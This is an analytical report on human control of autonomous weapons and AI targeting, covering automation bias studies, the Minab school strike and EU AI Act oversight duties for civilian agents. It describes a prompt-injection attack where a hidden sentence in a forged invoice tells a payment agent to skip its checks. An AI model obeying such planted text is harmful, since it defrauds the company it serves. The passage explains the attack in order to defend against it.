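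Australia criticised "meaningful human control" as "vague and subject to differing interpretations" but accepted "context-appropriate human control and judgment" as a pragmatic compromise, although the second phrase seems no more exact. The United States was more consistent and opposed both. Reaching Critical Will reports that at a consultation in May 2025, the US argued for relying on the requirements of IHL instead of "a subjective approach" that varies with each state and its policies. But the American directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is subjective in the same way, because the Department of Defense decides what is appropriate.

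Two of the September proposals tried to prevent the weakest readings. Bangladesh did not want indirect control to become "merely remote or procedural". Nigeria wanted the text to require that control, whether direct or indirect, remain sufficient for people to make informed judgements and ensure compliance. "Sufficient" is also vague, but Nigeria's wording at least ties control to a purpose.

The Group could go further by specifying that context may change how people exercise control but never removes the need to anticipate and limit the effects of the particular attack. Under that rule, a timer and a boundary on the munition would count as indirect control because they restrict what it can hit. A training course alone would not be enough. If jamming made it impossible to recall the munition, the commander would have to shorten the search or choose another weapon rather than accept less control.

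### Whether the text adds to existing law

Australia told the Group that control and human judgement are "not a distinct legal obligation" but a means of complying with IHL. Israel and Türkiye take much the same view. This might suggest that the wording adds nothing to a commander's existing obligations.

But the ICRC also denies that it is asking for a new rule. It argues that users must already be able to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do, so the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It therefore concludes that all the listed measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Both claim to describe existing law, so agreeing that the text "adds nothing" would not settle their dispute.

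The American position is between these two. The United States considers three measures always necessary under the existing rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. But it considers intervention and self-destruct mechanisms sometimes not feasible. It also complained that a draft measure was too weak because it required only that people "can" limit the effects, not that they actually do so where the law requires it.

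Austria was more open about wanting a new concept. Replying to the United States in May 2025, it argued that autonomous weapons pose new challenges and so require one, as other weapons had before them. It also maintained that the concept was not far from existing law, citing the rules on precautions in attack, one of which requires an attacker to cancel a strike when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Denmark said that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that using an autonomous weapon always requires some human involvement to comply with existing rules.

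Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed treaty rules on precautions. It recorded that the paragraphs using "must" apply to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations, and that accepting them did not mean recognising them as settled customary law. Türkiye could therefore accept the same wording as Norway and still deny that it is obliged to do everything Norway must do.

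The reference to "international law applicable in armed conflict" is also ambiguous. When the United States proposed this wording, Norway understood it to include human rights law wherever that law applies in war, and Australia thought it covered the law of state responsibility. Human Rights Watch later complained that the final report had been narrowed from all international law to IHL alone.

The dispute resumed at the review conference in November. Løvold reports that delegates discussed a sentence under which a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". The final mandate did not settle whether the instrument would be limited in this way.

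Drafters could resolve most of this ambiguity by naming the legal source of each measure. For example, they could cite the rule on proportionality next to the duty to assess expected harm. No such rule requires a limit on the number of engagements, so states would have to either accept that limit openly as a new commitment or reject it. Some would reject it, which is probably why the drafters left the sources out.

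### Who decides whether a state has complied

Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control is an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, but that its "specific forms and methods" should be left to states. This is reasonable if it only means that states may choose their own procedures. Armies have different weapons and staff procedures, and it doesn't matter much whether a commander records his limits in a written order or in a computer, as long as other people can tell whether the limits were good enough. The position becomes a problem if each state also decides alone whether its methods were good enough. Russia did not distinguish between these two readings in its statement, and said it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions on these weapons.

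One draft measure required a human to assess the applicable legal obligations. According to the English interpretation, China regarded the understanding of such obligations as "internal affairs" on which there can be no uniform standard, so it wanted to delete the detail about what the person must assess. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report requires states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

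Austria warned the same preparatory meeting that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. India and the United States proposed measures milder than a common standard. India wanted states to use the Group to discuss how they are implementing the agreed elements at home. The United States suggested voluntary exchanges about national practice, partly to build confidence. Such exchanges would be useful, but a state with a careless practice could stay silent or describe only its best weapons.

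An instrument could require each state to publish the limits it normally sets for each type of autonomous weapon, and to keep records of individual attacks for investigators. For the convoy strike, the record would contain the order, the surveillance reports available at launch, the area and time limits, and the test results for the target profile. States would not have to disclose source code, which would respect Türkiye's stated concern. They would still want to keep some of the information secret during a war. They could delay publication, or they could show the full record to a national investigator outside the chain of command, though a foreign government would then have to trust that investigator.

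### The case for leaving the wording vague

Any of the 128 parties could have blocked the September text, and none did, largely because the wording was vague. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair reminded delegates that the report could not simply list what each of them wanted. Portugal argued that the Group could be more flexible because it was not negotiating a treaty. France thought states could refine some elements later, and Britain expected lawyers and engineers to work out the principles elsewhere. The Group might not have agreed on any text if it had insisted on settling whether one judgement at launch is enough.

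Not every loose word served this purpose. The chair replaced "substantially" with "material" because he thought "substantially" had an "unhelpful ambiguity", though "material" is hardly more exact.

Weapons also differ too much for one set of numerical limits. A ten-minute limit would be sensible for the convoy munition but dangerous for a ship's gun that has to protect a crew all night. For this reason, the United Arab Emirates warned the Group against imposing a single model of human control. The argument supports flexible limits, but not leaving it unclear who must set them. A treaty could let a commander choose ten minutes or ten hours and still require that the commander, not the manufacturer, make the choice and record the reasons.

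A loose international text also leaves governments free to adopt stricter rules. The German defence ministry's guidelines on human control, for example, go further than the Geneva wording. States that want such rules can act without waiting for Russia's consent, and their practice may later give negotiators a tested model. But a ministry can change its own guidelines, and they do not restrain another country's army.

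Ukraine gave perhaps the most balanced account. It acknowledged that control and judgement remain "not entirely defined" and that leaving a term undefined can be a deliberate strategy, provided states do so "with our eyes open". But it warned that certain actors could exploit the missing definition to act against the letter and spirit of the law. It therefore supported adding criteria, including a human determination based on the anticipated effects of an attack. Ukraine compared this with the "reasonable military commander" standard used by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. That standard is also vague, but a court outside the commander's own army applied it, and there is no equivalent court to apply the Geneva wording.

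The argument from consensus is good for a text that only prepares for a future instrument. It would be much weaker for a binding treaty with the same wording, because states would be promising to do something without having agreed what it was.

### Honest disagreement and bad faith

A state uses an ambiguity in bad faith when it accepts a phrase in public while relying on a reading that it hides, or that it would reject if an enemy used it. A state can prefer a weak rule or have an interest in the result without acting in bad faith. Israel makes the Harpy and Türkiye makes the Kargu-2, so both have reasons to resist a strict standard, but their legal arguments could still be right.

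Singapore and Finland look like clear cases of honest disagreement. Each named a specific difficulty with the Irish proposal. Singapore offered to work on alternatives, and Finland identified the words it wanted removed. Türkiye's statement is self-interested but open. Other delegations heard Türkiye's interpretation before they adopted the text, so they can't complain of being misled.

Russia's objections to a negotiating mandate in November were obstructive but open, so other states knew what they were giving up to keep Russia on board. Its position on human control is harder to judge. Russia's claim that states should choose their own methods of control would be an ordinary disagreement about regulation if it described the methods it uses and let others criticise them. But if it cited human control to defend a strike and refused to explain who had controlled what, it would be using the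 claim only to end the discussion.

China's interventions are the hardest to reconcile with one another. It told the Group that human control should be a core element and supported returning to "human judgment and control", the order that campaigners preferred. In the same statement, it asked to remove the limits on duration, area and scale. Those limits would give the phrase most of its practical content. China argued that different battles call for different measures, but it wanted to keep the limit on types of target and proposed building in deactivation and self-destruct functions "as needed". China may sincerely prefer flexibility, but a government that wanted credit for supporting human control without accepting many constraints would probably take the same position.

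How consistently a state applies its reading of human control is better evidence of whether it believes that reading than its statements of principle. If a state argues that a programmer's choices amount to human control when its own munition hits a bus, but condemns an enemy for a similar strike by a similar munition because "no human was in control", it does not believe its own reading. A state's response to clarifications also helps show whether its objections are sincere. A government that objects to a rule because it would disable air defences should accept the rule with an exception for air defences. If it instead raises a new objection each time drafters meet the previous one, its stated reasons are probably not the real ones.

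States could also test each other's interpretations before anyone fires a weapon. During the September session, UNIDIR ran four workshops in which delegates discussed realistic scenarios and the legal questions they raise, according to UNODA. Governments could publish written answers to the same scenarios, specifying for a convoy strike who must judge it, what that person must know, how long the judgement lasts and when the attack must stop. If Norway and Singapore gave the same answers, their dispute over capacity "throughout the operation" would be mostly about wording. Opposite answers from two states that both accept "control and human judgement" would show negotiators which sentence to rewrite. Other states would have good reason to doubt the sincerity of a state that endorsed the phrase but would not apply it to any scenario, even an invented one that revealed no military secrets.

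## Whether a person who approves a strike controls it

Every standard of human control relies on somebody exercising judgment, whether by approving a single strike or by setting the limits of a search. But a person can have the information and controls needed to judge a strike and still add nothing to what the software has proposed. Article 36 and the American delegation both described an operator who presses the button by reflex, but neither explained how to distinguish that operator from one who is exercising judgment.

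One reason people approve too easily is automation bias, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines as relying on an AI decision aid more than its reliability justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that this can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a furniture lorry because the screen labels it a military truck. In an error of omission, she fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example by not looking for a bus that the software didn't flag. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice that is more reliable than their own judgment.

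### What an approver needs

The operator on the convoy road had eight seconds and a still image of a truck. More time would help her only if she could use it to get information from a source other than the munition that proposed the target, such as live video from a second drone or a call to soldiers watching the road. Without another source, she could not discover a mistake that the munition cannot detect.

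A person who approves strikes has to be trained in how the munition fails as well as how to operate it. She should know, for instance, whether it confuses cargo trucks with freight vehicles in fog. But repetition can undo good training. Military Times (2026) describes a medical machine that stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that its operators got used to pressing a key to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator kept restarting it and unknowingly gave repeated overdoses.

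The person approving a strike must also be able to refuse without damaging her career. If she approves a bad target, the blame is shared with the software, the database and several colleagues, but she alone is blamed for letting the enemy escape if she refuses a good one. Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum, with its record of refusals, creates a similar imbalance.

### Experiments with AI advice

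Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision of the American directive, and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or to an enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, they then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

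Horowitz and Kahn estimate that participants with a moderate background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people overconfident about what AI can do. The rate also varied with skill at the task, from more than 25% among participants who got every practice round wrong to 18% among those who got every round right.

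These percentages measure how often people changed their minds. They are not rates of automation bias, because changing one's mind was sometimes the right thing to do. The participants were civilians answering a survey, but the researchers expected this to matter little because they saw no reason why the public would do the task differently from the military personnel who would normally do it.

Their next study suggests it does matter. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

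| | Comparable civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 702 | 236 |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of the easier trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for trials where the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of the easier trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The fourth row is the most useful for judging an approver because it shows how people responded when the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice. Wrong AI advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the civilians, but still about one time in twelve. The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they described it as still undergoing testing (4.6%).

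The last row seems to overstate how often people turned down good advice. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of algorithm aversion and count 516 trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44% of rounds, which would give about 519 trials in total. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had nothing to reject.

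According to the researchers, this is the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging about training but doesn't prove that training made the difference, since West Point selects its students and they did the task three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. In the easier rounds, the cadets could also see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves, which many approvers can't do. The researchers left the harder rounds out of the error count because nobody could verify the answers.

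The study could not reproduce other conditions of combat. No cadet had a commander waiting for an answer, had been awake for twenty hours or had already approved sixty targets that day. Their adviser was also wrong at random, whereas a system that armies adopt should be right most of the time. Greater reliability could make the bias worse, because an earlier review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make significantly more such errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The study didn't test errors of omission, so it cannot show whether the cadets would have noticed a school that the software had not mentioned.

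### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air defence systems with very similar automation. Both can identify incoming aircraft and missiles and fire at them without human input while a person watches. Both also have a mode in which the system identifies the threats and a person fires. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares how the Army and the Navy used them.

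Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default mode, and critics said crew training emphasised "rote drills" over judgment. The Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. CSET reports that, as a result, crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews launched eleven times and shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to Breaking Defense. Three people died. When the Tornado was hit, Patriot batteries were in automatic mode, so the crew's only role was to stop a launch. Brookings notes that Raytheon, the manufacturer, has called this kind of override "man-in-the-loop", though by the usual definitions the crew was only "on the loop".

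The F-18 was shot down after the Army had introduced safety measures meant to put people firmly in control. According to CSET, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, and a person approved firing on a misidentified aircraft. A rule requiring human approval of each launch would therefore not have prevented all of the incidents. Breaking Defense quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot for 35 years, as concluding that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

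The Navy relied more on its people. Several qualified sailors help identify each contact on Aegis, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The crew was fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had received warnings of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

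Kahn and colleagues describe this as the crew rejecting a correct output. CSET's account says more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The crew needed better reasons to trust Aegis if they distrusted it, or a clearer display or a colleague assigned to read the altitude aloud if they misread it under stress. In either case, a crew that simply accepted Aegis's output would have held their fire.

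A handful of accidents can't establish which service had the better approach, particularly since the ships and the batteries faced different threats. The accidents do suggest that an approver should check again, if there is time, when her reading disagrees with the system's. But a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* accident, required crews to assume a contact was an enemy if it did not answer the electronic identification signal and time was short, which decided those doubtful cases before anyone on the ship had looked at them.

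### Lavender and the level of confidence

Israel has used software called Lavender in Gaza to search large databases of suspected combatants and recommend people as targets. According to early press reports, operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn and colleagues think these reports were probably wrong. They cite a later *Washington Post* investigation and argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders required in a target under their rules of engagement.

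If the early reports were right, the operators were approving strikes without judging them. The later account implies that much of the important human judgment went into setting the confidence threshold. As a hypothetical example, suppose a commander accepts a threshold at which 5% of the people recommended are not combatants. A list of 2,000 names would then include about 100 people by mistake. The commander has exercised real control over how many errors the list contains, but he doesn't know which names are wrong and has not judged any individual.

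The threshold account is not reassuring in itself, because somebody still has to find the wrong names before a strike. Whether reviewers can do this depends on how much time and independent information they have for each name. A lower threshold produces a longer list with a larger share of mistakes and leaves reviewers less time per name.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts 156 dead, including 120 children. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, reports that at least 123 children died, and a UN mission counted 157 deaths.

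The school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian military base. According to Just Security, satellite images later confirmed that the school became separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, when it gained a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. Officials told Bloomberg that some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

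American forces were choosing targets with help from the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built to combine intelligence and speed up targeting. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Torpey adds that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described a series of preventable failures, including relying too much on AI.

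CNN's sources differed in emphasis, saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). KEYT, a local broadcaster, attributes the decision to senior commanders who were rushing to provide targets at the start of the war.

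Both accounts can be true, but they describe different mistakes. Officers who trusted a recommendation because it came from Maven showed automation bias. Commanders who bypassed a warning to check the record did not, since they chose speed over following the software. Approvers who trust Maven too readily need a recent image and the habit of looking at it. To keep commanders from bypassing warnings, the platform could block a strike on an old record until somebody rechecks it, or at least require a commander to sign a reason for going ahead.

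Nobody with a stake in the matter has cleared this up:

- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September 2026 in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. By November the company was promoting a focus on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of the targeting platform, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role Claude had played (Stan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). This is plausible, since a court later found that the company could not directly see how the Department used the model.
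- President Trump first blamed Iran. In the summer he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).
- The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, although members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a human made the final decision. He is probably right, but that explains little, because a person who spent ten minutes looking at only the old database entry might have approved the target as readily as one who spent ten seconds. The important questions are who approved the strike, whether that person saw a recent image or the warning, and what would have happened if they had refused.

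Some experts would put less blame on AI. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Larry Lewis, who used to advise the State and Defense Departments on the same subject, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies current military practice can speed up such errors. On this view, an old database could have led to the same strike without Maven. That is true of a single target, but American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and at that pace people are less likely to have time to question an outdated record.

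### When recommendation leaves less control than autonomy

As far as anyone has reported, the Minab strike involved no autonomous weapon. People chose a fixed site and fired missiles at it. The definitions of autonomous weapons therefore do not cover the strike, and the American directive's rules on testing and review presumably did not apply to Maven. The attackers still had a legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target.

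A warship's crew approves none of the shots its Phalanx gun fires in automatic mode, but the crew knows what the gun will fire at, can see what is around the ship and can switch the gun off. An officer who approves a recommended target from a database entry may not know what the strike will hit or what is around it. By the standard of meaningful human control, the crew has more control than that officer, although only the officer is in the loop.

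The difference grows with the number of targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed over two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. Some of those two thousand were in a position to notice if a barracks had become a school, although much of the work that the software replaced was presumably slow and dull, and machines may do it more accurately. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target, and that ensuring meaningful human control is getting harder.

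The 1,000 targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't measure the time per approval, because planners had probably prepared many targets beforehand and many officers worked at once. Only the military's own records could show how long each person had.

### How to detect approval in name only

Those records could reveal a good deal without any new technology. Decision time is the simplest thing to measure. If it takes at least two minutes to open a recent satellite image and compare it with the database, an officer who approves a target after twenty seconds did not make that check. A longer time does not prove that she did, since she may have spent four of five minutes on the phone, and an army could raise its average by adding a compulsory delay. A short time may also be reasonable if she studied the site the day before. A log of which images and reports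 she opened would be better evidence, though it would not show whether she thought about them.

Inspectors could also compare how often approvers refuse with how often the system is wrong. Suppose tests show that 4% of recommendations are mistaken, or about 40 in 1,000. If the approvers refused only five of 1,000, they caught at most one mistake in eight. But if they refused 40, they might have refused 40 valid targets and approved every mistaken one. The error rate in the field may also differ from the rate in tests, and an officer who knows that inspectors are counting refusals can refuse a few doubtful targets to improve her figures.

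Testers can answer this more directly by inserting recommendations they know to be wrong and counting how many the approvers catch. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a similar method from healthcare that measures how people perform when the AI's output is strong, mediocre or poor. The researchers found that experts often struggle to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

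A test for the Minab problem could pair an old record that lists a site as a barracks with a recent image that shows a playground there, and give officers as much time as they would have in a war. It would have to take place in an exercise, because somebody might act on a planted error in a live system. People are more alert in exercises, so the test would probably overstate how many errors officers catch in a war. The result would also be imprecise unless the testers planted many errors. If officers caught 45 out of 50, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. The result would apply only to the kind of error tested, so officers who reliably spot a playground may still miss a hospital that has moved into an office block.

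The authority to refuse is the hardest of the four conditions to measure. An army could record how often superiors overrule a refusal and whether officers who refuse get worse assignments. Frequent overruling would be a bad sign, but a lack of overruling might be one too, because officers who expect to be overruled stop refusing. Anonymous surveys could help distinguish units where officers feel free to refuse from units where they have given up on refusing, provided the officers believe the surveys are anonymous.

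Lewis considers checking the results of a strike more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. For each strike, an assessor would compare what the approver believed about the target with what the missile hit. This could catch mistakes that none of the other measures would, including errors in the database. But the check comes too late for the people at the target, and it can be hard to establish from the air who was inside a building. Some failures are easier to see. According to Torpey, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab.

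## What human oversight of civilian AI agents requires today

An AI agent is a civilian AI system that pursues a goal through many actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, with little human input. A company that uses one has to decide which actions a person should approve and how to keep that person from approving everything by reflex. European law will eventually set detailed human oversight requirements for some AI systems, but they do not apply yet and may never cover an agent that only pays bills.

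### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a bicycle company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account number, finds the matching order, and checks that the warehouse has recorded the delivery. It then pays the invoice or writes to the supplier with a question. A clerk who used to do this work now supervises the agent.

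The agent might pay an invoice twice or misread €1,250.00 as €125,000. A fraudster might copy a real supplier's invoice and change the account number. They could also hide a sentence in the document instructing the agent to skip its checks. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text.

Before the agent starts, the company can limit the damage it could do by restricting its *permissions*. For example, the agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, which it cannot edit, up to €2,000 per invoice and €20,000 per day. If the bank enforces these limits, even a deceived agent cannot lose more than €20,000 in a day. Merely instructing the agent to respect the limits gives much weaker protection, because it may misunderstand the instruction or follow a hidden one instead.

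The agent can stop and ask the clerk to approve larger payments, using what developers call an *approval prompt*. The prompt is useful if it shows her the invoice, the order and any change of account number, and if she has time to call the supplier on a phone number she already had. If it shows only "Pay €4,300 to Hansen Metals?", she has little to check.

With *monitoring*, payments go through while a person or another program looks for odd patterns, such as three payments to one supplier within an hour. *Logs* record what the agent read, what it did and who approved it. They can't prevent a bad payment, but an accountant can use them afterward to find its cause.

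The clerk also needs a way to stop the agent. Closing its window may not be enough if it has already scheduled forty payments for the night, so she must be able to withdraw its access to the bank and cancel those payments separately. An instant euro transfer arrives within ten seconds, so she can realistically stop one only before it is sent.

### Whether the invoice agent counts as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, the main law on the subject, entered into force in 2024 and does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. It has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models sufficient to cover them, though it still calls its thinking on agents preliminary. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal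 applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition may not capture agents' autonomous actions.

Most of the Act's oversight duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

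Paying companies' invoices is not on the list, so an agent sold only for that purpose is almost certainly not high-risk. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. They also exclude systems that assess only companies' creditworthiness, even though that is closer to a listed use than paying invoices is.

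The classification could change if the bicycle company also used the agent to rate freelance designers when deciding who gets more work, which is close to the listed uses in employment. Because it had changed the system's intended purpose, the company might then take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or puts it on the market under their own name. The company could not avoid this by splitting the work among several agents, since under the draft, linked agents are assessed as a whole when they serve a high-risk purpose together.

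Requiring human approval does not take a system off the list either. According to the European Commission, a person's involvement can at most help show that the system does a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human's work or improves work a human has completed. This is sensible, because otherwise a provider could avoid the oversight rules by adding an approval button, without having to show that anyone using it understood the system.

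Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk if the seller presents it as suitable for practically any office task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements show the agent screening job applicants. Two identical agents that pay invoices could therefore fall into different classes because their sellers market them differently. This gives sellers a reason to be precise about what an agent is for, but it could also make many general-purpose agents high-risk if the final guidelines keep this approach.

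### What Article 14 asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Suppose the bicycle company also uses an agent to shortlist job applicants for its recruiter. In its recruitment examples, the European Commission classifies as high-risk a system whose recommendations affect which candidates are referred to employers.

The text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable the recruiter, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

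- understand what the agent can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

A recruiter overseeing an AI agent that screens applicants would need to know, for instance, whether the agent handles foreign qualifications badly and whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a ranking. She must be able to put a rejected applicant back on the list. Stopping the agent safely might mean leaving no rejection emails waiting to be sent.

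Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to oversee the system, with measures scaled to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not generally require that person to approve each decision. Whether she actually exercises oversight depends mainly on her and her employer.

The provision on automation bias unusually writes a psychological finding into law, but it requires only awareness of the bias. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but would find it much harder to establish whether the recruiter remembers it after reading two hundred applications. People who know about a bias may also still have it. The article does not require anyone to test the recruiter with planted errors, although a provider could use such a test to show that oversight is effective.

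A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a station with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If each person independently missed one wrong match in ten, both would miss only one in a hundred. The benefit shrinks if both look at the same blurred photograph, or if the second knows what the first decided. Requiring them to check "separately" seems to rule out the second problem but does not solve the first. The law also allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a wrong match can do most harm, if EU or national law treats the double check as disproportionate.

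### What Article 26 adds for the company using the system

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer of a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The bicycle company could not assign oversight to a trainee who has no authority to overrule the shortlist.

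The company must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the agent. If it has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. It must report serious incidents immediately. It must keep any of the agent's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. It must tell its workers before using the agent on them, and tell applicants that it is using the agent to help make decisions about them.

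The duty to give overseers authority is perhaps the most practical part of these rules, because a company can put it in a job description that an inspector can read. But Article 26 sets no maximum caseload, so a qualified recruiter with full authority and eleven seconds per applicant would meet the literal description of an overseer. An inspector who objected would have to argue that the recruiter lacked the "necessary support".

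### Which duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have no finished European standard that shows how regulators will judge a stop button.

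Some systems will have even longer to comply. If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the high-risk duties apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years, but an agent may get a new underlying model every few months, and the regulation does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change. It probably should when the new model behaves differently enough that the old tests and instructions no longer describe it.

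Several other parts of the Act already apply to agents of any class. The bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people have applied since February 2025. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have covered agents that interact with people or generate content, so an invoice agent that writes to a supplier's staff should normally make clear that it is an AI. Companies must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. None of these rules requires the clerk to approve a payment or be able to stop one.

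| Text | Status in December 2026 | Effect on an agent that only pays companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, bans and staff knowledge of AI | Binding | Applies, but requires no approval of payments |
| AI Act, transparency | Binding since 2 August 2026 | Applies if the agent interacts with people or generates content |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | None, unless the agent counts as high-risk |
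| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding since 2018 | Little, unless a decision seriously affects an individual |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | Advice only |
| American standards work on agents | Voluntary | Advice only |

### Human intervention under the GDPR

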